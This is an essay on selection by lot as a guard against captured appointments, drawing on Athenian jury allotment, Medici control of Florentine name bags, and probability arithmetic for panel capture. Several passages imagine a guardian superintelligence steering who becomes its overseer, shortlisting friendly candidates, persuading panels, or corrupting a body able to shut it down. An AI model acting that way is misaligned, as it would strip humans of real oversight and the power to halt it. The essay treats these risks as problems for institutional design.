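# Choosing overseers by lot: sortition as a defence against manipulated appointment

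## What selection by lot is meant to prevent

Sortition is the selection of people for a public role by lottery. Classical Athens filled its juries and most of its magistracies this way, several Italian republics of the Middle Ages and Renaissance built lotteries into their constitutions, and courts in the English-speaking world still call jurors at random. In recent decades governments have also convened citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly chosen residents who study a public question and recommend an answer. In each case, the pool is the set of people whose names can come up. The draw is the random step, done with cubes, balls, paper slips or software. The panel is the group that then serves together.

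One old reason for using a lottery is to stop a powerful party from choosing the people who are supposed to check it. An appointment is manipulated when an interested party influences who gets the role, as when a bank persuades a minister to name the bank's former lawyer as banking regulator. If the bank instead hints to a sitting regulator about a well-paid job, it is influencing someone already in the role, which calls for different remedies. Either can end in capture, where a body serves the party it exists to check.

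The same worry applies to a guardian AI, a hypothetical superintelligence that humanity entrusts with its protection from catastrophe while human overseers supervise it. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose a committee appoints the overseers and relies on the guardian AI for background checks, or for forecasts of which candidates would do the job well. The AI could tilt each choice slightly towards people inclined to agree with it. After several rounds, every overseer might be honest, qualified and lawfully appointed but unlikely to object to anything, so supervision would have failed without anyone breaking a rule. Could a lottery prevent that, and how much expertise would be lost?

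### Keeping reasons out

Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010) that every argument for or against a lottery depends on one "sanitizing effect", meaning that a lottery produces a decision based on no reasons, good or bad. An appointer who can weigh a candidate's competence can also weigh the candidate's loyalties, so an outsider who wants a particular result can try to influence that judgement. A draw removes this opportunity, provided that nobody can predict or rig it.

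The obvious drawback of a draw is that it ignores competence as thoroughly as it ignores loyalty. A reviewer of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reduces the argument to the claim that a lottery is the proper method when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones it also keeps out.

Stone's test is qualitative, but it is easy to write down. Let *G* be the value of an overseer chosen on merit, *B* the value of one chosen for loyalty to the overseen party, and *R* the value of a random member of the pool. Let *q* be the probability that the interested party controls the appointment. The lottery does better when

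$$R > (1-q)\,G + q\,B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{G-R}{G-B}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that overseers chosen on merit would catch 90% of violations, randomly chosen ones 60%, and ones picked for loyalty 10%. A lottery would then catch more violations on average than appointment if the chance of a manipulated appointment exceeded 37.5%. Training that helps randomly chosen overseers catch more violations lowers this threshold, and so does a task simple enough for amateurs. In practice, the chance of manipulation is hard to estimate, especially when the manipulator hides it well.

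Adrian Vermeule (2012), reviewing Stone's book in *Perspectives on Politics*, accepts the trade-off and adds that nobody can settle it in advance for all settings. Vermeule also thinks Stone has missed cases where people disagree intractably about what counts as a good reason. If one group wants to choose by merit and another by need, a lottery can be everybody's second choice. Vermeule suggests that such disagreement may explain the use of lotteries in classical Athens better than a fear of corruption does. Both explanations can hold, and they plausibly would for a guardian AI, since people who disagree about what makes a good overseer may still agree that the AI should not pick the overseer.

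A lottery can prevent partiality and can give everyone the same chance, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites the philosopher Matt Cavanagh for the point that it can do one without the other. For example, a draw might give each rural resident twice a city resident's chance of being selected. The chances are unequal, but the draw still does not help the overseen party as long as a public rule sets the weights and that party did not write it.

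### Blocking factions and mirroring the population

Oliver Dowlen, a historian of sortition, argues in *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009) that the main political potential of the lot is to protect the selection of officials from people who would subvert it for private or partisan ends, whether a single tyrant or competing factions. In his view, other benefits, such as easier access to office for ordinary citizens, are secondary and derive from this protection.

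The historical record mostly supports Dowlen. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), the political theorist Samuel Bagg draws on Dowlen's earlier book and traces the same purpose through Athens, the late medieval Italian republics, and jury trials in England and its American colonies. In Athens, lots made it hard for anyone to place followers in office systematically. Cirone and Van Coppenolle, in *Bridging the Gap* (2019), studied the French Third Republic, which used a partly random procedure to choose its parliament's budget committee. Records of deputies from 1877 to 1914 show that the procedure brought in young, skilled, middle-class members at the expense of influential elites. In 1910 the parties took control of committee assignments.

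Yves Sintomer's *The Government of Chance* (2023), however, finds that medieval and early modern governments always combined the lot with election or co-option (existing members choosing new ones), and used it mainly to channel competition within the elite. Lots often stopped one noble family from shutting out the others, while everyone else remained excluded.

Most modern advocates of sortition have a different aim. They want a panel that mirrors the population, which political theorists call descriptive representation. They argue that a few hundred people drawn from everyone will resemble everyone in income and opinion as well as in age and sex, and will therefore decide roughly as the whole people would if it had time to study the question. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* (2013), list eight benefits that advocates attribute to sortition. They note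 that descriptive representation gets the most attention, but they rank the prevention of corruption and domination above it. One of their reasons is that resembling other people does not give anyone authority to act for them.

The two aims call for different designs. A body meant to mirror the public needs several hundred members drawn from the whole population, and service must be compulsory because volunteers differ from people who would decline. Training undermines this aim by making members less like the people they represent. Athenian boards of ten and modern juries of twelve are too small to mirror the public, but a draw can still keep an interested party from choosing their members. Delannoi and colleagues conclude that randomly chosen citizens do best as impartial guardians of the political system, for instance by enforcing ethics rules on legislators, and that training is welcome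 for such work. *Allotted chambers as defenders of democracy* (Malkopoulou and Stone, 2022) develops this into a proposal for randomly selected chambers that would take over the routine defence of democracy from courts and legislatures. Overseers of a guardian AI would be guardians in this sense. Their resemblance to the public matters less than their selection without the AI's involvement, although resemblance also gives them some protection if the AI has not won over the public.

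### Where influence can enter

A lottery protects only one step of a longer process from manipulation. Delannoi and colleagues call random selection corruption-proof "at the level of selection, at least", but an interested party that cannot influence the draw can still try to influence the process at seven or more other points.

1. The rules. Somebody decides which posts to fill by lot, how large the panel is, how long it sits and what majority it needs. Whoever can change these rules can also abolish the lottery.
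2. The pool. A party can control whose names go in, or win over the people whose names are already there. The political scientists Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, expect that if random citizens made climate policy, energy companies would simply work on the opinions of all citizens.
3. The willingness to serve. If people may decline, those with a cause or a sponsor accept more often. Heavy penalties for misconduct in office make this worse, according to Landa and Pevnick, because cautious people then stay away.
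4. The draw. Someone can rig it, predict it, or repeat it until the result suits. Bagg considers this unusually difficult, because a lottery is simple enough for rival factions to watch.
5. Screening, meaning any non-random test of fitness before or after the draw. Screening lets reasons back in, and whoever applies the test can use bad ones.
6. The information given to the panel. Newcomers depend on whoever briefs them, and regulators who rely on an industry for their facts often end up favouring it.
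7. The agenda. The facilitator, the person or system that runs the meetings, may decide which questions come up, in what order and in what words.
8. The use made of the verdict. If it is only advice, the recipient can ignore it. If it binds, officials can delay until the panel has gone home.

The list leaves out bribes, threats and promises of later employment because they act on people already chosen. Critics and defenders of sortition disagree sharply about these pressures. Landa and Pevnick argue that random officials would be easier to buy than elected ones, because they don't face the next election, which a politician who sells out may lose. Catering to a rich future employer may also be the best way for them to profit from being selected. Bagg, who proposes juries of random citizens to review particular official decisions, replies that such people have no political career for anyone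 to threaten or advance, and that cash bribes are much easier to police than career incentives.

Much of the disagreement arises because they are considering different kinds of bodies. Landa and Pevnick write mainly about legislatures with broad powers. They point out that long terms give outsiders time to cultivate members, while short terms leave members dependent on permanent staff. As Bagg says, a panel that answers one narrow question in a few days can avoid much of this problem. But the good behaviour of existing citizens' panels is weak evidence that overseers with real power would behave as well. As Landa and Pevnick note, interest groups have had little reason to corrupt bodies whose conclusions are not binding. A guardian AI would have ample reason to corrupt a panel that could shut it down.

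### The arithmetic of capture

How far does the draw itself protect a panel when some of the pool already belongs to the interested party? Suppose the party controls a share *p* of a large pool, everyone has the same selection probability, everyone drawn serves, and the party's people vote together. For a panel with an odd number *n* of members, the chance that the party gets a majority is the binomial sum

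$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* captured members. The factor $p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance of one arrangement of captured and free seats, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such arrangements. For a panel of 11, the sum runs from *k* = 6 to 11.

| Share of the pool controlled | One overseer | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 501 |
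|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 8% | about 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99% |

If the party holds 30% of the pool, it wins a majority on a panel of 11 about one time in thirteen. On a panel of 501, its chance is below one in a hundred billion billion, because large panels closely match the pool they are drawn from. For the same reason, a large panel gives no protection once the party has won over most of the pool. At 55%, the party is more likely to win a majority on the panel of 501 than on the panel of 11, and very likely to do so.

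Delannoi and colleagues say that a citizen-wide pool is "almost impossible to corrupt", but also that sortition "can do nothing" if most people want office for corrupt purposes. These remarks seem to conflict, but they can both be true because buying half a nation one person at a time is ruinously expensive, while changing its opinions may not be. In Boston Review, a reviewer of the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's *Lottocracy* asks why people drawn from among voters would think any differently from them if powerful interests can shape what voters think through the media. A superintelligence with exceptional powers of persuasion would make that question harder to answer.

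The calculation also depends on its assumptions, and small departures from them can matter more than the size of the panel. For example, the party's people may be more willing to serve than others. If the party controls 30% of the pool and all its people accept when called, but only 35% of the others do, its share of those who serve is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35), or about 55%. This moves the party from the top row of the table to the bottom row, even though it has recruited nobody.

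The voting rule matters too. If halting a guardian AI requires a two-thirds vote, a panel of 11 needs eight votes, so four captured members can prevent a halt. A party with 30% of the pool gets at least four members about 43% of the time. On a panel of 501, the party can block a halt about 5% of the time. If the AI instead needs the panel's permission to act, the two-thirds rule works against the party, because permission then requires two-thirds of the votes.

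Repeated draws also help the party. If each panel of 11 has an 8% risk of a captured majority, the chance of at least one captured majority in ten independently drawn panels is about 56%. That risk may be acceptable for routine decisions that a later panel can reverse, but it is much less acceptable if a single vote could permanently release the AI from supervision.

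## Athens: jurors drawn on the morning of the trial

In about 409 BC Athens lost Pylos, a fort on the south-west coast of Greece, and prosecutors blamed the general Anytus. He bribed the jury and went free. Aristotle, in *Athenian Constitution*, names him as the first person to bribe a jury.

In Anytus's day, Athens drew 6,000 jurors at the start of each year and, as historians reconstruct it, assigned each of them to one panel for the whole year. Anyone who expected a trial could find out months ahead who was likely to judge it, which made it easier to bribe a jury, even one with hundreds of members. Agents may have approached jurors in groups of ten, which would explain why the Greek verb for bribing a jury, *dekazein*, contains the word for ten.

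The city responded by moving the decisive draw closer to the trial. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, reconstructs a first step in the 390s, partly from a scene in a comedy by Aristophanes. An annual draw still decided who would serve and put each man in a lettered group, but a second draw on every court day now assigned the groups to courts. A briber could still find out who was in each group, but not which group would hear the case. By the middle of the fourth century, the city had also abandoned fixed groups. It drew individual jurors in the morning, distributed them among the courts and had their verdict by evening.

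Drawing jurors on the morning of the trial made bribery much more expensive. Suppose a defendant facing 500 jurors expects 200 of them to acquit him anyway. He needs 50 more votes, because a tie counted as an acquittal. If the panel is fixed for the year, he can learn the jurors' names and bribe 50 of them. If the city draws the jury from 6,000 men that morning, he has to bribe about 600 to get an average of 50 onto his jury, and any of the 600 might report him. Timing would also matter for a guardian AI, because it could study its overseers if it learned their names a month early.

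### The procedure, step by step

The closing chapters of *The Athenian Constitution* describe the mature system, probably from the writer's own observation. Scholars cite the work under Aristotle's name, but one of his pupils probably wrote it between 335 and 321 BC (Crochetière, *Democracy and the Lot*, 2013).

Athens divided its citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe's jurors into ten sections of roughly equal size, so a pool of 6,000 would have had about 60 men per section. A juror owned a ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme (home district) and his section's letter. The surviving tickets are bronze, but by Aristotle's time they were made of boxwood.

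1. Jurors who wanted to serve that day went to their tribe's entrance and dropped their tickets into ten chests, one for each section. A servant shook the chests. An archon, one of the city's nine senior magistrates, then took one ticket from each, and its owner hung the other tickets from that chest in a column of slots on the allotment machine, the kleroterion. Aristotle explains that a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.
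2. The archon released black and white cubes from a tube on the side of the machine. A white cube selected a whole row of tickets and a black one rejected it. Until then nobody could know who would serve.
3. Each selected man drew a counter, shaped like an acorn, with the letter of a court on it. He showed it to the archon, who dropped his ticket into that court's chest. This was meant to stop anyone from collecting jurors of his choice in a particular court.
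4. An attendant gave the juror a staff in the colour of his court's entrance, so that he would stand out if he walked into a different one. His ticket had gone ahead of him, and he could collect it and his pay only at the right court.
5. Once the courts were full, two magistrates, themselves picked by lot, put cubes in the courts' colours into one box and cubes with the names of the presiding magistrates into another. They drew from both boxes together to pair each magistrate with a court. No magistrate could know in advance which jury he would get.
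6. The presiding magistrate drew ten of the jurors' tickets, one from each tribe. Five of these men, again by lot, ran the water clock and counted the votes, and the other five organised the payment of the jurors. Nobody could bribe the timekeeper or the tellers beforehand.

The fifth step kept magistrates from knowing their court in advance. It also settled which jury would hear which case, because each magistrate presided over the kinds of case that belonged to his office. By then the jurors were already in their seats. Someone who rigged the first draw would have gained little without rigging the later ones too. If he had got ten friends selected on a day when five courts sat, the draw of acorns would have put about two of them in each court.

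A court heard either one public case or several private cases in a day. Jurors listened to timed speeches and voted without formal discussion, so a bribed juror had little chance to win over the others. Each juror had two bronze ballots, one with a hollow stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He hid the stems with his hand as he dropped one ballot into the urn that counted and the other into an urn for discards. A briber therefore couldn't check whether a juror had voted as agreed. Historians usually give a similar reason for the secret ballot in Roman elections, as Taylor notes in *From the Whole Citizen Body?* (2007).

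### Fifty jurors from one tribe

A jury of 500 needed 50 men from each tribe if the tribes contributed equally. Suppose 300 men of one tribe turn up, 30 from each section. The tribe has two machines with five columns each, one column per section. Each machine then holds 150 tickets in 30 rows of five.

Aristotle specifies one white cube for every five jurors. The number of white cubes and each man's selection probability are therefore

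$$\frac{50}{5} = 10 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10 \times 5}{300} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Each machine gets five white cubes and 25 black ones. The archon releases them one at a time. The first cube decides the top row, and each later cube decides the next row down. Aristotle adds that the ticket-hangers are among those selected. If he means that they served automatically, the tribe's ten ticket-hangers took ten of the 50 places, and eight white cubes were enough to fill the other 40.

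Letting one cube decide a whole row saved time, since 60 cubes could deal with 300 men. It also kept the sections balanced, because every row held one man from each of five sections, so five white cubes on each machine gave every section exactly five jurors. Conover, in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, argues that jurors could most easily have colluded within their tribes and letter groups, and that the procedure broke up both. The drawback was that men in the same row were selected or rejected together. Five friends from different sections could have exploited this only if five ticket-hangers had placed them at the same height, and the acorns would then have separated them.

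In 1939 the archaeologist Sterling Dow pointed out a flaw in the machine. If one section sends only 20 men while the other four on its machine send 30 each, only the top 20 rows are full. Crochetière, following Dow, thinks that incomplete rows could not take part, so the 40 men whose tickets hang lower down would have no chance of being chosen. A dishonest ticket-hanger could put the tickets of people he disliked in those rows. Each tribe used two machines, so a short section could affect only the four others on its own machine. Moving tickets from long columns to short ones would have reduced the damage further, but no ancient source records whether anybody did this.

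Much of the machine is a modern reconstruction. Scholars long took the word *kleroterion* to mean a room, until Dow matched Aristotle's description to slotted stone slabs from the Agora, the city's main square. The standard English translation of Aristotle still has "rooms". No tube has been found, but traces on the stone suggest that it was bronze and detachable, according to DFG 3D-Viewer's *Kleroterion* (2023), the report on a digital model. Nobody knows how the archon released one cube at a time, and the cubes may have been balls. The rule that one cube decided a row is also an inference, though a strong one given Aristotle's ratio of one to five. Most surviving machines come from a later period. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, dates a group of them to the 160s BC, more than 150 years after Aristotle's pupil wrote. The familiar picture of a complete pair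 is Dow's drawing *Reconstruction of allotment machines based on actual kleroterion I 3967*, reproduced on agathe.gr.

### How much bribery remained

Historians disagree about how well this worked. Lang (1994), in *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora*, says that large juries, selection by lot and the random assignment of cases "precluded bribery or corruption". Conover is less confident, because Athenians kept complaining about corrupt courts. They had three kinds of public prosecution for judicial bribery, one of which carried the death penalty, and a fragment of the comic poet Eubulus mentions the sale of jury allotments. No example of these prosecutions survives. That could mean that bribery was rare or that it was hard to detect, and Conover accepts that nobody can measure how effective the reforms were. He concludes that they moved Athens, over time, towards less disruptive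 kinds of corruption.

Drawing jurors by lot could not prevent some of the corruption that remained. Aka (2024), in *Εὔθυναι et procès pour corruption et malversation à Athènes*, concludes from earlier scholarship that corruption was common in Athens, but this conclusion covers public life in general, not just the courts. Ambassadors and speakers in the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, were easy to identify and approach. The pool of potential jurors was also vulnerable. In 346/5 BC Athens re-enrolled every citizen because people feared that resident foreigners had got onto the citizen lists through corrupt trials.

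Lotteries for minor offices had a similar problem. They were evidently easy to corrupt when a small local body ran them. The city had once shared some of these posts out among the demes, and Aristotle reports that the demes sold them. Athens then moved the draw to the tribes, which were much larger, but the demes still chose the dockyard guards and the members of the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business.

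James Headlam, whose 1891 study was long the standard work, explained the lot mainly by purposes other than preventing tampering. In an 1892 review that Equality by Lot (2020) reprints in part, Reginald Macan summarised these purposes as forming bodies that represented the whole people and making sure that offices rotated. This explanation suits the magistracies better than the courts. Headlam wrote his dissertation in 1890, before the publication of *The Athenian Constitution*, which repeatedly explains steps in the jury draw as ways to prevent tampering.

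Evidence of manipulated votes is also thin. Archaeologists found 190 potsherds with the name of the politician Themistocles on them, apparently written by about 14 people. They were ballots for an ostracism, a vote to exile a citizen, and some scholars suspect that Themistocles' enemies prepared them to hand out. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen doubts that an organised group was responsible, and Taylor agrees because nobody used the ballots.

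The draw gave no protection against persuasion, because a good speech worked on whichever jurors the machine had selected. Litigants had to speak for themselves, but from the late fifth century they could hire professionals to write their speeches. Lang describes how Lysias, one of the best of these writers, made each speech sound like the client's own plain words. A superintelligence could persuade randomly chosen overseers in the same way, with far more skill than these speechwriters.

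The pool left out most of the people who lived under the courts' decisions. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not serve, nor could men under thirty, debtors to the state or citizens who had lost their civic rights. Lysias, a resident foreigner, could not sit on the juries he wrote speeches for. Knag, in *Let's toss for it*, cites an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 adult male citizens, so the 6,000 jurors were perhaps 15–20% of that group. Jurors were volunteers, and their pay of three obols (half a drachma) a day, less than an ordinary day's wage, appealed most to the old and the poor. Critics complained that pay had lowered the quality of juries.

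### Checks on magistrates

Magistrates served for a year, so a briber had much more time to influence them than to influence a jury. Athens filled about 1,100 magistracies a year by lot (Crochetière, citing Hansen) and also subjected the magistrates to other checks.

Most magistrates sat on boards of ten and held office for one year. A citizen could hold each civilian post only once, except a seat on the Council, which he could hold twice. An outsider who wanted to control a board had to win over several people, often from different tribes, and start again with new members the next year.

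Before taking office, a magistrate went through a scrutiny, the *dokimasia*. According to Aristotle, examiners asked a candidate for archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs and household shrines stood, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had done his military service. Witnesses confirmed the answers, and then anyone present could accuse him. At one time, a single examiner cast the vote if no accuser came forward. Later the whole body voted, so that it could still reject a candidate who had got rid of his accusers.

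The scrutiny screened candidates for citizenship, character and, in practice, political loyalty, but did not test whether they could do the job. Lang describes two cases from the years after the Thirty, a brutal oligarchy that ruled Athens in 404–403 BC. When Mantitheos was chosen by lot for the Council, opponents accused him of having served in the Thirty's cavalry. He answered that his name was on a list of prospective cavalrymen but not on the list of those who had served. In the other case, Philon's accuser said that he had robbed people during the crisis and that even his mother had not trusted him to bury her.

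Enemies of a candidate could use the scrutiny to unseat him. Athens limited this danger by giving the decision to bodies chosen by lot. Archons had to pass scrutiny by both the Council and a jury, and the jury had the final say. A faction would have needed to control hundreds of randomly chosen people to misuse the process.

The audit, the *euthynai*, took place at the end of the year. Ten auditors and ten assistants, also drawn by lot, checked the accounts of everyone who had held office and brought them before a court. A magistrate who had embezzled money or taken bribes repaid ten times the amount. According to Conover, the penalty for bribery could also be death, and any citizen could make the accusation. Citizens could denounce a magistrate for a serious offence during the year without waiting for the audit.

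These rules partly answer Landa and Pevnick's objection that randomly chosen officials need not worry about re-election, because every Athenian magistrate knew when strangers would examine his conduct. Audits work less well against favours that leave no trace in the accounts, which may be why the city also invited accusations from anyone who had noticed misconduct.

### The expertise objection

Socrates thought that choosing rulers by lot was foolish. According to his follower Xenophon, he argued that nobody would pick a pilot, a carpenter or a musician this way, although their mistakes do far less harm than a magistrate's. Headlam, in *Election by Lot at Athens*, replies that Socrates was "an irreconcilable in politics" who criticised all the city's institutions, and that the surviving attacks on the lot come from opponents of democracy. Headlam's reply may explain why Athenians were unimpressed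 by the argument, but it doesn't refute it.

Athens elected its military commanders instead of choosing them by lot. The Assembly voted for ten generals, the cavalry commanders and other officers, and they could be re-elected any number of times. It also elected ambassadors and some financial officials. Ten times a year the Assembly voted on whether the generals were doing their duty, and it sent any who lost the vote to court.

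The posts Athens did fill by lot were mostly narrower. Boards of amateurs checked weights and measures, kept the streets clear and made sure that bakers priced bread in line with wheat. Some officials had trained help. The road commissioners had a crew of public slaves, and each of the three most senior archons could name two assistants, who faced their own scrutiny and audit. But the city also used the lot for work it had once reserved for well-known and trusted men. Athens had formerly elected the clerk who kept the public records, but by Aristotle's time it chose him by lot.

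Elected experts therefore ran the wars, and randomly chosen amateurs judged the experts afterwards. Overseers of a guardian AI would likewise supervise work they could not do themselves. People who can't assess a difficult decision may judge it by its result, and so punish bad luck and miss incompetence that happened to turn out well. The Athenian record shows this risk. The main bribery law covered gifts given or received "to the harm of the people", and Conover finds that trials depended largely on whether the outcome had been bad. Athenians convicted the general Timotheus of bribery after he failed to help his colleague Chares. They also held generals to account for failing to capture cities. Modern trials offer better evidence on how well jurors follow technical matters.

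Taylor finds that election favoured candidates from demes near the city, while the lot spread offices widely across the territory of Athens. She also finds surprisingly little evidence of bribery in Athenian elections, given how often people alleged bribery in the courts and on embassies, and suggests that elections may not have seemed important enough to manipulate. The orator Isocrates, however, complained that Athenians elected the most blatant offenders as generals even though the law punished bribery with death.

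Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that Heraea, a town in Arcadia in the central Peloponnese, switched from elections to the lot because voters kept electing the people who canvassed for office. He mentions the case briefly and doesn't say whether the town was better governed afterwards.

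## Florence and Mexico: drawing from a list that an interested party has filled

Athens let most citizens over thirty volunteer as jurors and focused on making the draw hard to rig. Florence went further and chose its government by lot, but it drew only from names that a committee had approved. Whoever controlled the list could therefore decide who governed without rigging the draw. The Medici, a family of bankers, did this for much of the sixty years after 1434.

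### From nomination to office

Florence introduced selection by lot in 1328, and the system was stable from the mid-1340s. It filled the republic's three highest bodies. The Signoria headed the government and consisted of eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice. Two colleges advised it, one of twelve Good Men and the other of sixteen Standard-bearers of the Companies, who led the city's militia. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, the introduction to a database of Florentine office holders, and *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describe the procedure similarly.

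1. Neighbourhoods and guilds nominated candidates, who had to belong to a guild.
2. A commission voted on each name in what Florentines called a scrutiny. The 37 men then in office sat on it, together with 80 prominent citizens whom they had selected. A majority was enough to approve a candidate. The city aimed to hold a scrutiny every five years.
3. Officials called accoppiatori put slips with the approved names into bags. Each office had its own bags, divided by neighbourhood and by whether a man belonged to a major guild, such as the wool masters, or a minor one, such as the bakers. Friars kept the bags under lock and key in the church of Santa Croce.
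4. Shortly before a term ended, officials brought the chest of bags to the government palace, where a notary drew slips in front of the men in office.
5. The notary checked each man whose name came up. He drew again if the man had died, was away from the city, owed taxes or was too young, or if he or a close relative had held office too recently. In Florentine usage, a man whose name came up was "seen", and one who also passed the checks was "seated".

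The Priors and the Standard-bearer of Justice served for two months, the Good Men for three and the Standard-bearers of the Companies for four, so the city had to fill 150 places a year. A man who had just served could not return to the same office for a year, or take a place in either of the other two bodies for four months. His relatives had to wait eight months. The minimum age was 40 for the Standard-bearer of Justice and 30 for everyone else. From 1374 a man could refuse a place by paying a fine.

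As with the Athenian boards, short terms made bribery a poor investment. Drawing lots also kept any one family from dominating for long, which Belloc and colleagues consider its main purpose. The scrutiny was a weaker safeguard because the men in office voted on who could succeed them and chose most of the other voters.

The ruling group exploited this well before the Medici did. From about 1387 it filled half of the major guilds' places among the priors from a small bag, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men it considered loyal. According to Brown University, the records show that the notary had to draw fewer names from the small bag than from the general one before he found somebody eligible, presumably because whoever filled it had left out men who would fail the checks.

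### The draws of 1433 and 1434

In the 1420s Florence fought expensive wars against Milan, then tried to conquer neighbouring Lucca. Taxes and forced loans did not cover the cost, so the city also took voluntary loans from rich citizens. Cosimo de' Medici lent it 155,887 florins between 1430 and 1432, more than two and a half times as much as the next largest lender. He had a lot to lose if his enemies governed, and a draw could put them in charge at a few days' notice.

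That happened in September 1433. The new Signoria included men close to the Albizzi, one of the leading families opposed to the Medici. It summoned and exiled Cosimo. According to *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (Belloc, Galbiati and Drago, 2024), his opponents accused him of trying to manipulate the selection of the government. They also accused him of favouring the war against Lucca and profiting from his loans.

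Five more Signorie held office while Cosimo was away. In August 1434 the draw produced one that included his friends. It took office on 1 September and called an assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a temporary commission with special powers. The balìa recalled Cosimo on 29 September and exiled Rinaldo degli Albizzi, the leader of his opponents.

Both sides seem to have avoided drawing lots straight after their victories. The official register of draws does not name the Signoria chosen in October 1433, just after Cosimo's banishment, or the one chosen in October 1434, just after his return. Brown University suggests that these offices may have been filled *a mano* ("by hand"), in effect by appointment. If so, the Albizzi faction went back to drawing lots while the bags still held the names of enough of Cosimo's friends to bring it down, a mistake Cosimo did not repeat.

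### Filling the bags

The Medici changed who handled the names, but they kept the lottery and left the constitution formally unchanged. Cosimo himself seldom held office. The table, based on a summary by Belloc and colleagues, compares the procedure for choosing the Signoria before 1434 with the one the Medici used.

| Step | Before 1434 | Under the Medici, for the Signoria |
|---|---|---|
| Approving candidates | The men in office and 80 citizens | A balìa that the men in office named |
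| Filling the bags | Accoppiatori, who followed the scrutiny votes | Accoppiatori, with wide discretion |
| Keeping the bags | Friars of Santa Croce | Accoppiatori |
| Drawing names | A notary | The notary and the accoppiatori |

The Medici concentrated on the body that could exile people. For the two advisory colleges, the accoppiatori still followed the scrutiny votes and the friars still kept the bags.

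The accoppiatori's discretion over which names went into the bags made the draw almost irrelevant. If a bag holds 100 names, 40 of them opponents of the Medici, each draw has a 40% chance of producing an opponent. If the accoppiatori put in only six names, all of them friends, the chance is zero, however honestly the notary draws. Under selection by hand, the accoppiatori picked a few suitable men in this way shortly before the draw, and the lottery decided only which of them served. They did not do this every year, but they could return to it when they felt threatened.

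An AI that ranked candidates for a shortlist of overseers would be in the same position as the accoppiatori. It could ensure that every possible winner suited it without tampering with the draw.

The Medici also ordered entirely new bags, which mattered because under the old rules a new scrutiny did not cancel earlier ones, and the notary drew from the oldest bags first. A faction that won power therefore had to live for years with names its rivals had approved. In the first decades of the fifteenth century, the register shows the notary drawing more and more names of dead men, because officials kept merging old bags with newer ones. With the Medici's new bags, the number of dead men fell sharply, while the number of men below the minimum age rose. Belloc and colleagues explain that the regime added the names of people too young to serve to signal that they might belong to the elite later.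 The regime risked nothing by doing this, since an under-age man could not take the seat even if his name was drawn.

Belloc and colleagues studied 34,546 draws in Florence from 1393 to 1479, which led to 10,375 terms of office. Eligibility checks turned away about seven in ten of the names drawn, and these checks gave officials another possible way to exclude opponents. Rejections for unpaid taxes rose from the late 1420s. Better tax records explain much of the increase, but Belloc and colleagues cannot rule out that some of these rejections were political.

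To test whether the draw was fair, they checked whether a man's surname predicted how often his name came up. They took the factions of the most important families in 1426 from earlier research. Between 1393 and 1426, only three families of known faction came up significantly more often than others, one that supported the Medici and two that opposed them. In the two later periods, 1427–1456 and 1457–1479, every family of known faction that came up unusually often belonged to the Medici network. By the last period, every family of known faction that came up unusually rarely was an opponent.

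Someone who looked only at how widely Florence shared out its offices would have missed all of this. The concentration of seats among families hardly changed, and if anything fell. The Ridolfi held the most seats before 1427, but their share fell from 1.57% to 1.22% and later to 1.06%. Between 1427 and 1456, 145 families that had held no seats in the previous period took about a fifth of the total. They were richer on average than the families already in office, and many had resented paying high taxes without a say. Admitting them gave the Medici grateful supporters and made the government look more open. Diversity among the overseers of a guardian AI would be similarly poor evidence of their independence if the AI had helped choose which new groups to admit.

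The weakness of this arrangement was that the Medici held no legal power of their own. In 1494 Cosimo's great-grandson Piero alarmed the city's elite by making concessions to the invading king of France. The members of the three governing bodies turned against him and exiled him, and he had no formal authority to stop them. Controlling who entered office had not guaranteed that officeholders would obey the Medici.

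### What a term of office was worth

Belloc and colleagues also asked whether capture made office more profitable. They matched office holders to tax surveys from 1427, 1457 and 1480 and ranked households by the value of their real estate. Each extra term a man had held before the Medici period was associated with ranking about one percentile higher in 1427.

That does not mean that office had made him richer. A man took his seat only if he had paid his taxes and was in the city, and wealthier or more capable men may have passed these checks more often. To separate the two explanations, the study used the number of times a man's name was drawn as an instrument, meaning something that affects how often he held office but should have no other connection with his wealth. Before the Medici, the notary drew slips at random, so if office made people richer, men whose names came up more often should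 have ended up richer too.

The method takes two steps. It first estimates how much higher a man ranked for each extra time his name was drawn, which was 0.018 percentiles. It then estimates how many extra terms he served for each extra draw, which was 0.274. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a whole term:

$$\frac{0.018 \text{ percentiles per draw}}{0.274 \text{ terms per draw}} \approx 0.07 \text{ percentiles per term.}$$

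The estimated financial return per term is practically zero, and Belloc and colleagues conclude that office brought no financial return before the Medici. But the estimate is very imprecise. It rests on 484 men and has a standard error of 1.26, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.4 percentiles per term to a gain of about 2.5. How often a man was drawn was also not pure luck, because men with their names in several bags came up more often than men with their names in one. The result fits the view that the old system kept office from being lucrative, but it can't establish it.

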